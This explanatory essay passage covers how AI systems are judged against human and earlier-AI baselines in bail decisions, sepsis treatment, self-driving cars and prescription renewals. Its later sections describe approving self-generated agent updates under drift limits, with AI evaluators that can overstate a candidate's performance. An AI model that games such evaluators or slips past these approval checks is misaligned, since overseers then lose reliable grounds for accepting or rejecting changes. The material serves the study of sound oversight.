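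Their study relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 commit crimes, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. An algorithm could then pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 6 of those 10 committed crimes, the remaining 80 would account for 12 crimes, compared with the strict judge's 14. Both groups have 80 defendants, all of whom were actually released, so their outcomes are known.

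This comparison assumes the two judges see similar defendants. It also tests the algorithm only in combination with the lenient judge, who has already jailed 10 people, perhaps for reasons not in the records.

In one of the study's simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Jailing fewer people means releasing some whom judges jailed, so the simulation had to assume how they would have behaved. If judges had good unrecorded reasons for jailing people whose records made them look safe, the simulated benefits are too large. The most cautious assumption is that everyone the judges jailed would have committed a crime if released, but then an algorithm could hardly ever prove that it was safe to release more people.

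Judges may also care about things the algorithm does not predict, such as violence or racial inequality. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. That makes it less likely that the judges were simply pursuing a different goal.

### Improving a fixed rule

Courts and governments often use deterministic rules, which always give the same result for the same facts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges receive the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for a defendant's age, current charges and criminal record. A defendant with at least 4 points on one of its scales gets a warning flag for violent crime. For example, a 30-year-old with 2 points for a violent charge, 1 for another pending charge and 1 for a previous non-violent conviction has 4 points and is flagged.

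Everyone with 4 points is flagged, so the records contain no information about what would happen to them without the flag, and importance sampling cannot estimate it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and Jiang fill the gap by assuming a limit on how much results can change between neighbouring scores. Suppose a rule treats everyone with a score of 4 or more, and treatment succeeds for 70% of people with a score of 4. If the success rate changes by at most 5 percentage points from one score to the next, treatment would succeed for at least 65% of people with a score of 3 and at least 60% of those with a score of 2.

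| Score | Success now, untreated | Lowest possible success if treated | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 65% | Treat |
| 2 | 62% | 60% | Leave untreated |

The new rule differs from the old one only where even the worst case is an improvement. If the assumption is true and data is unlimited, it cannot do worse than the old rule. With limited data, the method uses confidence bounds on the observed rates. In one of the paper's simulated examples, it improved results by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible rule.

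The researchers applied the method to an experiment with 1,891 cases in Dane County. A single judge heard them all and saw the assessment in 948 of them, chosen at random. Because the algorithm only makes recommendations, the effect of a new algorithm depends on both how the judge would respond to it and what the defendant would then do. The paper's general method for this situation assumes the worst case for both.

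The analysis of the flag used an 80% confidence level, lower than the usual 95%. The researchers set the limit on how quickly the flag's effects could change at three times the largest difference they had estimated between neighbouring scores, a rule of thumb that the data cannot confirm.

If a violent crime was less than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary flag, the method raised the threshold from 4 points to 6, which removed 95% of the flags. Otherwise, it kept the existing threshold.

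The new threshold might still allow more violent crime. The researchers said the flag's effects were ambiguous, and the method could recommend a change only because they had included a penalty for each flag in the score. The guarantee covers the combined score, so a county that wanted no increase in violent crime would need a separate limit on violent crime. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the overall recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

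### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs, combines most of these problems. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a system that learned from hospital records to recommend these doses (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). They reported that the value of its choices was on average "reliably higher" than that of human doctors' choices.

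The system worked as follows:

1. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours.
2. In each block, the system assigned the patient to one of 750 states, based on measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results.
3. It could choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.
4. It learned which choices led to survival, using the records of 13,666 patients.

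The researchers built 500 versions and kept the one whose 95% lower bound was highest on a separate set of records. Choosing the highest of 500 bounds invalidates that bound, but the researchers then tested the chosen version on 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI and 56.9 for the doctors.

The effective sample size could still be tiny. Doctors gave a fluid dose close to the AI's recommendation about 36% of the time. If matches in different blocks were independent, the chance of a match in all 18 blocks would be 0.36¹⁸, or about one in 100 million, and even 79,073 stays would probably not include one complete match. Matches are not independent, because a patient who needs little treatment in one block will often need little in the next. The estimate may therefore depend heavily on a small number of patients who were not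 very ill.

Rare doses are another concern. The system must learn about 18,750 pairs of states and dose combinations (750 states times 25 combinations). The training records contain at most about 246,000 blocks, an average of 13 per pair, and doctors use some combinations far less often than others. A few patients who survived by chance could therefore make an unusual dose look best. A small change in a patient's measurements could also move the patient into another state and sharply change the recommended dose. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the system's recommendations for individual patients.

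Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the AI's recommendations. A useless policy that always recommended no vasopressor could produce the same pattern, because its recommendations would match the doctors' decisions mainly for patients too well to need one, and those patients would also be the most likely to survive.

The paper acknowledged that the system needed testing in clinical trials. The university's announcement, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, was less cautious and said the technology "was found to predict the best treatment strategy for patients". *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) gave further details of the methods. It described the system as making useful recommendations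 "towards" optimal decisions, which is a more modest claim than saying it had learned the optimal treatment.

Later work has used the system to study how doctors respond to advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because the AI's doses matched those of human doctors and others because they differed. Such studies can show whether advice changes prescriptions, but not whether patients would live longer.

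### The OVISS vasopressin study

The most prominent recent successor to the AI Clinician addresses the narrower question of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on records from 227 other hospitals.

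| In the 227 hospitals | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours from start of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the model's (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The estimate comes from old records and is adjusted for recorded differences between patients.

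To measure how easily hidden confounding could explain the result, the researchers calculated an *E-value*. The formula is

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

where R is the risk ratio, turned upside down if it is below 1. When deaths are common, analysts can approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, which here is 0.90. R is then 1/0.90 = 1.11, and E is 1.46. A hidden factor associated with both matching care and death by a ratio of 1.46 could therefore explain the whole effect. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect.

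Prompt treatment of the infection could be such a factor. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC'S of AI* that the data did not include which antibiotics patients received or whether doctors had brought the source of the infection under control. A hospital team that gave antibiotics and controlled the source quickly might also start vasopressin at the times the model recommended.

The result also depended on the researchers' choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or when they weighted every part of the score equally. Murray and colleagues also point out that a death subtracted 20 points from the score and a reduction in the norepinephrine dose added 1, so enough small reductions could outweigh a death.

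Clinical trial results for vasopressin are less encouraging. Murray and colleagues cite a combined risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, for drugs of this type. These trials did not test the model's timing, so they do not rule out a larger benefit, but OVISS did not test that timing on new patients either. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

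The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that is designed to test part of the idea. Hospitals switch between an early and a late strategy for starting vasopressin. The early strategy starts it when the dose of other vasopressors is a quarter of what the late strategy requires. The main outcome is death within 28 days. A better result for the early strategy would support the model's general advice, but it would not show that the model times the drug for each patient better than a simple threshold does.

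### A person, an AI, or both

Hospitals and courts usually plan to have an AI advise people, not decide alone. The candidate is then the person using the AI, and the two together can perform differently from either one alone.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 60 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 15 |
| Both wrong | 15 |

The doctor alone is right 70 times and the AI alone 75 times. A doctor who always knew when to accept the AI's advice would be right 85 times, and one who always chose wrongly when the two disagreed would be right 60 times. A doctor who accepted the advice in a random 40% of disagreements would be right about 72 times, which is better than working alone but worse than the AI.

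A full comparison therefore needs to cover the person alone, the person with the AI's advice, and the AI alone. Researchers can compare the first two fairly by randomly deciding whether a person sees the advice. They can measure the AI alone by letting it decide some cases or, if that would be too dangerous, estimate its performance from the data on the other two options. That estimate depends on the same assumptions about hidden confounding and missing outcomes as before.

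Most studies have compared only two of the three options: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI's help. The bail simulations and OVISS compared people to AI alone, while the Swedish breast screening trial and the Dane County experiment compared people with and without AI's help.

The most impressive results come from comparisons that test the AI alone, but in those comparisons the AI never made a real decision. Its advantage could disappear if people ignored its advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) reports that introducing AI systems to help diagnose sepsis has tended not to change treatment decisions or patient outcomes.

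People may also behave differently during an experiment. A judge who sees an algorithm's scores in half the cases might learn to weigh the other cases the way it does, which would make the two groups look more alike. Switching whole hospitals between strategies, as the vasopressin trial does, reduces this mixing only if staff do not carry habits from one period to the next. People who know researchers are watching may also work more carefully. If this affects both groups equally, the comparison is still fair, but the incumbent may perform better in the trial than it does in normal care.

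Comparing a judge with an algorithm also requires that both release the same share of defendants. If a judge overrides the algorithm to release more people, those released will probably commit more crimes in total, even if the judge is just as good at identifying dangerous defendants. Holding the release rate fixed separates poor predictions from a deliberate choice to jail fewer people.

The Dane County experiment came closest to covering all three options because the researchers had the algorithm's recommendation even when the judge did not see it, so they could identify every disagreement. But when the judge released someone for whom the algorithm had recommended cash bail, nobody could observe what that person would have done under cash bail.

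## Which human standard a machine should meet

Doctors and drivers vary so much in ability that "no worse than a person" could mean very different standards. A machine might have to match the average person, a careful and competent one, the best available expert, a person using current tools, or whoever would otherwise do the job, if anyone would.

### One AI against six standards

Suppose 100 doctors each read the same number of scans for signs of a disease.

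| Doctors | Errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 10 experts | 10 |
| 50 careful and competent doctors | 20 |
| 30 less skilled doctors | 40 |
| 10 tired or distracted doctors | 130 |

The doctors average 36 errors each. An AI that makes 30 beats that average, even though 60 of the 100 doctors make fewer errors than it does. The ten tired doctors cause more than a third of all the errors. If the hospital stopped them from reading scans, the average would fall to about 26 and the AI would no longer beat it.

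Now suppose that new software would prevent a quarter of the average doctor's errors, and that a trainee who makes 60 errors per 1,000 scans covers the night shift. Suppose also that 80 of every 1,000 scans show disease, which goes unnoticed if nobody reads them. With a margin of zero and every error rate known exactly, the verdicts are:

| Standard | Errors per 1,000 scans | Does the AI pass with 30? |
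|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 36 | Yes |
| Careful and competent doctor | 20 | No |
| Best available expert | 10 | No |
| Average doctor with the new software | 27 | No |
| Trainee on the night shift | 60 | Yes |
| Nobody | 80 | Yes |

The rule compares the AI with whoever makes the decisions now, the trainee at night and the doctors on duty by day. If a hospital required the AI to match the best expert, the trainee would keep reading the night scans and making twice as many errors as the AI.

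Using the actual decision-maker as the standard also has a weakness. An employer that hires too few doctors lowers the standard for the machine that will replace them. An AI approved because nobody was reading the night scans could end up reading the day scans as well, so an approval has to specify where and when the AI may act.

### Britain's two standards for self-driving cars

British law compares self-driving vehicles both with an idealised human driver and with what would happen without them. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

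The two aims can conflict. If a self-driving car compared with human drivers as the AI compares with human scan readers, it would be worse than a careful driver but could still make the roads safer by replacing average ones. If it mostly replaced careful drivers or bus journeys, it could achieve neither aim.

Under the Act, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that, in the secretary's opinion, can drive itself safely and legally in at least some circumstances. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or a margin by which the vehicle must outperform human drivers. The authorisation must specify the places and conditions it covers, and a company then takes general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to standard. Suspending an authorisation takes less evidence than granting one. The secretary can suspend it while officials investigate a suspicion that the vehicle has committed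 a traffic infraction or no longer meets the test.

In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft of the principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The department proposes to judge vehicles by their behaviour, such as whether they obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards and interact safely with pedestrians. It rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because it expects automated vehicles to drive too little in Britain in the near future to produce statistically significant results. Crash statistics would also arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

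The department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers and improve road safety. That assumption needs its own evidence. Human driving skills tend to go together, so an examiner can infer a lot from a person's good driving on a short test. But a machine could pass the same test and then fail in a situation that no human driver would find difficult. The department expects that automated vehicles may introduce different risks.

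People keep driving while proof is missing. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the rest of the Act is due to take effect in late 2027.

Until then, companies can apply to run driverless pilots. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The applicant must also show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A passenger service needs a further permit, and in London the local transport authority must consent. In September, Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the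 seat* that nobody had used this permit route. The cars that the British company Wayve runs through Uber have private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver.

### The United Nations rules

A draft UN regulation, No. 185, uses almost the same human standard. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

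Manufacturers bear the burden of proof. They must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, have auditors check how they manage safety, and keep monitoring performance after deployment (UN News, 2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the systems cannot rely on software that modifies itself as it learns on the road. Such software could soon make the system on the road different from the one the manufacturer tested. The law firm also describes a companion set of global technical rules, which Canada would have to implement through its own regulations.

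Manufacturers are largely left to explain what counts as a competent and careful driver. Proposed guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers could compare their system with a reference driver or assess its behaviour, and the guidance does not presume that either approach is better.

This flexibility can change whether an AI passes. Suppose one company counts all doctors except the ten tired ones as careful and competent, and another also excludes the 30 less skilled doctors. The first company's standard is about 26 errors per 1,000 scans, and the second's is about 18. An AI that made 22 errors would pass at the first company and fail at the second, although both used the same words and data.

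### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, eventually without a doctor approving each one. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The pilot is meant to help patients who struggle to get renewals because doctors are scarce or expensive. Without the AI, some of these patients may run out of medicine.

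According to Healthesystems, the pilot gives the AI independence in stages. A doctor reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every AI decision after it is made. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, instead gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean far more checking before the AI could act alone.

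Even under the lower threshold, a doctor is in charge while evidence accumulates. Utah's medical board had objected that the AI would authorise refills without clinical oversight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor approves every renewal in the first phase. If the AI refuses a renewal, the patient can have a free video consultation with a doctor, according to Axios.

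Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in about 6.5% of all cases, the AI recommended a renewal that the doctor did not agree with.

These figures do not show whether the AI is better or worse than doctors. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and either the doctor or the AI could have been wrong when they disagreed. A second doctor might also have sometimes disagreed with the first. To find out, Utah could give the same requests to two doctors and the AI, without telling the doctors what the others had decided, and ask independent experts to settle the disagreements. The state has started an independent review.

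The first phase is also too small to rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, 250 cases without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that such errors happen in fewer than about 1.2% of cases. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error in the next phase would lower that limit to about 0.24%, but those patients would have received their medicines before any doctor checked.

Utah has also had to decide which doctor to compare the AI with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need access to the health record kept by a patient's usual doctor. It weighs the advantages of that access against the information US clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. A doctor with the full record is a higher standard than a busy clinic that often works without it, and either could be the patient's real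 alternative.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars provide the largest comparison between machines and people doing the same job. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
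|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These results include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Waymo had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark.

Waymo built the benchmark in four steps:

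1. It took police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the counties where it operates.
2. It kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which excluded freeways.
3. It gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.
4. It raised the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police.

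The overall reductions are statistically significant, but some of the narrower results are not. Chance could explain the differences in head-on crashes in which an airbag opened (nine, against 13 in the benchmark) and in secondary crashes (19, against 30).

A reduction of 100% can also be weak evidence. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but the benchmark predicts only about 1.9 for the distance it drove there. Human drivers with that crash rate would have a 15% chance of no such crashes over the same distance. Less severe crashes are common enough to judge sooner, and Waymo had already found significant reductions in injury and airbag crashes there after 5.4 million miles.

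Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not publish them as a separate category. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated cars would have to drive without a death to support such a comparison. At the national death rate they used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a single death would leave the comparison inconclusive.

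Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation covers only situations where human drivers had fatal crashes, so it cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

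### Objections to the comparison

Differences between roads are the most serious problem in applying these results elsewhere. Waymo's local benchmark accounts for much of this problem within its own cities, though it does not adjust for the time of day, and those cities have little snow. It cannot show how the cars would perform in London. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) concluded that safety results from US cities would not necessarily carry over to London's complex roads. Under the British government's draft principles, any comparison with human drivers should likewise use data from comparable places and conditions.

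Critics can also question the adjustment for unreported crashes, which uses a national estimate that may not fit each city. But without it, the human rate for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. If some of those also go unreported, the comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are.

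The figures for injury crashes do not support the concern that the cars might protect their passengers by shifting risk to people outside. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, those involving cyclists 86% below and those involving motorcyclists 82% below. But crash counts leave out other burdens on people outside the car. The London Assembly heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, and about poor interactions with emergency services. A stationary taxi that delays an ambulance could lead to a death without any crash.

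Rates per mile also don't measure how far people travel. If a robotaxi replaces a human-driven car, it would have to drive more than five miles for every mile replaced before it caused more injury crashes. If it replaces a train journey or a walk, it may not remove any human-driven miles, so even a very safe car can add crashes. Applying British law therefore requires evidence about which journeys robotaxis replace, as well as how they drive.

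Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it represents the average driver rather than the careful and competent one required in Britain. Waymo explains that nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired, which makes a crash rate for those drivers hard to calculate. The comparison is still informative, because a careful driver would need an injury crash rate per mile below 18% of the average driver's to beat Waymo.

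A study with the insurer Swiss Re found that, across 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. This implies that people in the newest cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, which is only about a fifth of Waymo's reduction.

### How much safer the public wants machines to be

Surveys generally find that people want machines to be safer than the average driver, but estimates of how much safer vary. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, concluded from a survey in China that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark, so it would meet that standard if injury crashes were the right measure.

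When the bodies that review British law held a consultation, all respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the standard. In a later government consultation, 56% supported a "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one. People who respond to consultations are not a random sample, so these percentages are weak evidence of wider public opinion.

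The Department for Transport also commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was set above the average driver's. They found the phrase ambiguous and tended to describe good driving as a set of behaviours rather than as a crash rate. The department also cites a DG Cities study in which safety was not a priority for many respondents, but a standard above careful and competent could still significantly increase support.

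One reason to want a large improvement is that many people would be giving up their own driving, not the average person's. A sober, attentive driver could end up less safe in a self-driving car that is only slightly better than the average driver. But a passenger whose alternative is a tired taxi driver might be safer in the same car. A single figure for what the public will accept doesn't reflect this difference, and refusing every car that falls short of it can leave some people with a more dangerous driver.

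### Human baselines in AI tests

The same choice of standard arises in tests of general AI systems, which usually include far fewer people for comparison. A *human baseline* is the score people get on the test given to the AI. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 such baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable claims that AI had surpassed people.

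The example of the 100 doctors shows why it matters which people the AI is compared with. Suppose a developer picks five at random and measures their error rates perfectly. The five have a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten tired doctors, in which case the AI always beats the group's average. If they include none, the AI usually loses. Whether the AI had "beaten doctors" would depend largely on which five took part, and a reader could not tell how much the selection mattered unless the developer described how it chose them.

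OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses a more demanding standard, the work of experienced professionals. Professionals from 44 occupations prepared tasks based on their own work, such as legal briefs and engineering designs, and other experts compared the professionals' results with an AI's without knowing which was which. When the benchmark appeared, the experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of cases. OpenAI later reported shares of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

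An AI that scores 83% could still be worse than the professional on average, because the score measures how often the AI's work is worse but not by how much. If the AI's work were one point better in 83 tasks out of 100 and ten points worse in the other 17, it would average 0.87 points below the professional's. The tasks also come with instructions and the necessary files, whereas a person doing the job would often have to work out what was needed first.

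## Replacing one AI system with the next

An AI system often replaces an earlier version of itself. Developers can run both versions on the same cases, which avoids many of the problems of measuring people. But software can change every week, and the rule covers only one replacement at a time.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks, and its developers accept any new version that is at most one percentage point worse than the current one. If each version is one point worse than the last, the agent completes 80% after ten replacements. Every version passes because the developers compare it only with its immediate predecessor, and larger tests would not prevent the decline because the test results are already correct.

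### Drift in medical software

Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in diagnostic software. The FDA had just proposed that manufacturers could agree on a procedure for changes in advance and then release updates without a new review each time. The agency had not specified how to decide which updates to approve under such a procedure.

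Feng and colleagues judged each version by its sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom it detects) and its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. They simulated a manufacturer whose updates alternated between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity, each time by 2.5 points, while raising the other measure by 1.25. A single update could look like a reasonable trade, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

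The original software scored about 79% on each measure. These are the average results after 200 rounds of proposals:

| An update had to be acceptable compared with | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The current version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing updates with the first version stopped the drift here, but it works badly once the software has improved. In another simulation, the software started at about 70%, and the proposed updates got better for fifteen rounds, then alternately declined and recovered. When updates were compared only with the first version, the software finished at 75%, because a version that had lost much of the earlier progress could still beat the weak original. When each update had to be acceptable against every previously approved version, the software finished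 at 80%.

That stricter policy runs its comparisons in order, from the oldest approved version to the newest, and stops at the first failure. An unacceptable update can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail, so the error rate set for each comparison also limits the error rate of the whole sequence.

The protection slows real progress. When every proposal was four points better than the current version, approving everything gave an average sensitivity of 79% over the whole run. Comparing updates with the current version gave 77%, and comparing them with every approved version gave 75%.

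The stricter policy also fails if the ranking of versions keeps changing. In a simulation where proposed updates were worse on average but better at certain times, the policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) therefore looks for approval policies that can cope with changing data. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

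### Mistakes that add up

Drift can happen even when every test result is correct, but in practice some results are wrong. If each bad candidate has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of approving at least one is 64% after twenty bad candidates and 93% after a year of one a week. Testing twenty at once carries the same 64% risk, but in a series, an approved bad version becomes the incumbent and lowers the standard for the next test.

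Developers can limit the total by giving each test a smaller error rate. Feng and colleagues set a budget for any 15 consecutive rounds, and each test's share becomes available again once the test is old enough. This keeps approvals possible, but mistakes can still build up over many years. To limit the error rate for an endless series, developers can give test number *j* a share of

6δ / (π²j²)

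With δ = 5%, the first test gets about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. The shares never total more than 5%, as long as nobody restarts the count after a rejection.

### Evidence-Governed Evolution

Some agents now propose changes to their own prompts, memory and tools. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a procedure called Evidence-Governed Evolution for deciding which of these changes to keep:

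1. **Fresh test data.** Developers freeze the candidate and only then draw the test cases. If the agent revises the candidate after seeing the results, the revised version needs new cases.
2. **Improvement over the incumbent.** The candidate must beat the current version on at least one main objective, by an amount chosen in advance.
3. **Non-inferiority to a fixed reference.** On every ability that developers want to protect, the candidate may be worse than a stable earlier version only by a set margin.
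4. **Calibration of the evaluator.** Developers check whether the program that scores the agents favours the candidate, and correct the result.
5. **Limited release.** The candidate first handles a small share of the work or uses only some of its tools. If it fails, the incumbent returns.

The candidate must also respect hard limits, such as which data it may access, however well it scores.

Calibration matters because the evaluator is often another AI model, which may prefer a candidate's style even if its work is no better. Developers take a separate set of cases and score them both with the evaluator and with a more trusted method, such as human judges who do not know which version produced which answer. The difference shows how much the evaluator overstates the candidate's advantage. The lower bound on the real improvement is then

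measured improvement − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − measured overstatement − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

Here, n is the number of test cases and m is the number of calibration cases. The error rates of the two estimates, e and c, are their shares of the total.

Suppose the evaluator finds a 20-point improvement, and calibration shows that it overstates the improvement by eight points, so the best estimate of the real gain is 12 points. With 20,000 cases of each kind and e = c = 0.5%, the two allowances for chance are 2.3 and 4.6 points, so the lower bound is 5.1 points. The new system just passes if the required improvement is five points. With 5,000 cases of each kind, the allowances double and the bound falls to −1.8 points, so the incumbent stays.

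Comparing every update with the same fixed reference limits drift. If the reference completes 90% of tasks and the margin is one percentage point, no correctly approved version can fall below 89%, however many updates there are. But developers will eventually want a newer reference. Lonkar requires a separate test for that change and proves that the maximum total loss is the current margin plus the margins used in every change of reference. After nine changes with a one-point margin each, an approved version could be ten points worse than the original. Developers can at least calculate the maximum loss in advance and refuse to increase it.

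Lonkar tested the procedure only in simulation, with random numbers standing in for the results of real agents. Each of the 3,000 campaigns had ten candidates, each equally likely to be 25 points better than the incumbent or 10 points worse. When the evaluator overstated every candidate's performance by 25 points, the harmful ones appeared to be 15 points better than the incumbent. At least one harmful candidate was approved in 2,997 campaigns without calibration and in none with it.

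The calibration cases must resemble the test cases. In another simulation, the evaluator overstated performance by 5 points on the calibration cases but by 25 on the test cases, and every campaign approved a harmful candidate.

The amount of data may be a bigger obstacle. Under Lonkar's formula, an evaluator who wants to be reasonably sure of approving a candidate that exceeds one requirement by ten points needs about 85,000 paired comparisons for the first candidate and 232,000 for the hundredth. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the cost of a complex run by a leading agent at $5 to $15. Even at $5 a run, running both versions on 85,000 cases would cost about $850,000.

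Bhardwaj describes a cheaper test for drops of ten points, which needs about 100 runs in each scenario. With 50 scenarios, a check still costs $25,000 to $75,000, though stopping early when the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. The test's starting assumption is that the new version is no worse, and evidence is needed to show that it is worse. This reverses the burden of proof in the rule, so developers following the rule must keep the incumbent when the result is inconclusive.

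Testing a new system is much easier when a computer can run it on past data. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rules for ordering stock, then tests them on records of past demand. A manager can choose a simple, readable ordering rule as the reference for each period, and the system uses a new rule only if a confidence interval supports its safety relative to that reference. The new rules beat classical ones in 83% of comparisons on artificial data and 67% on real retail data. The safety guarantee assumes that results on past demand carry over to future demand.

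### Testing an agent with its reviewers

Organisations often have people check some of an agent's work, so a new version can change how much checking they need. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, test the agent and its reviewers as a single system. In their example, an agent reads hospital records and answers questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury soon after a scan. It also states how confident it is, and a clinician reviews any answer below a chosen level of confidence. The system's reliability is

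(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy)

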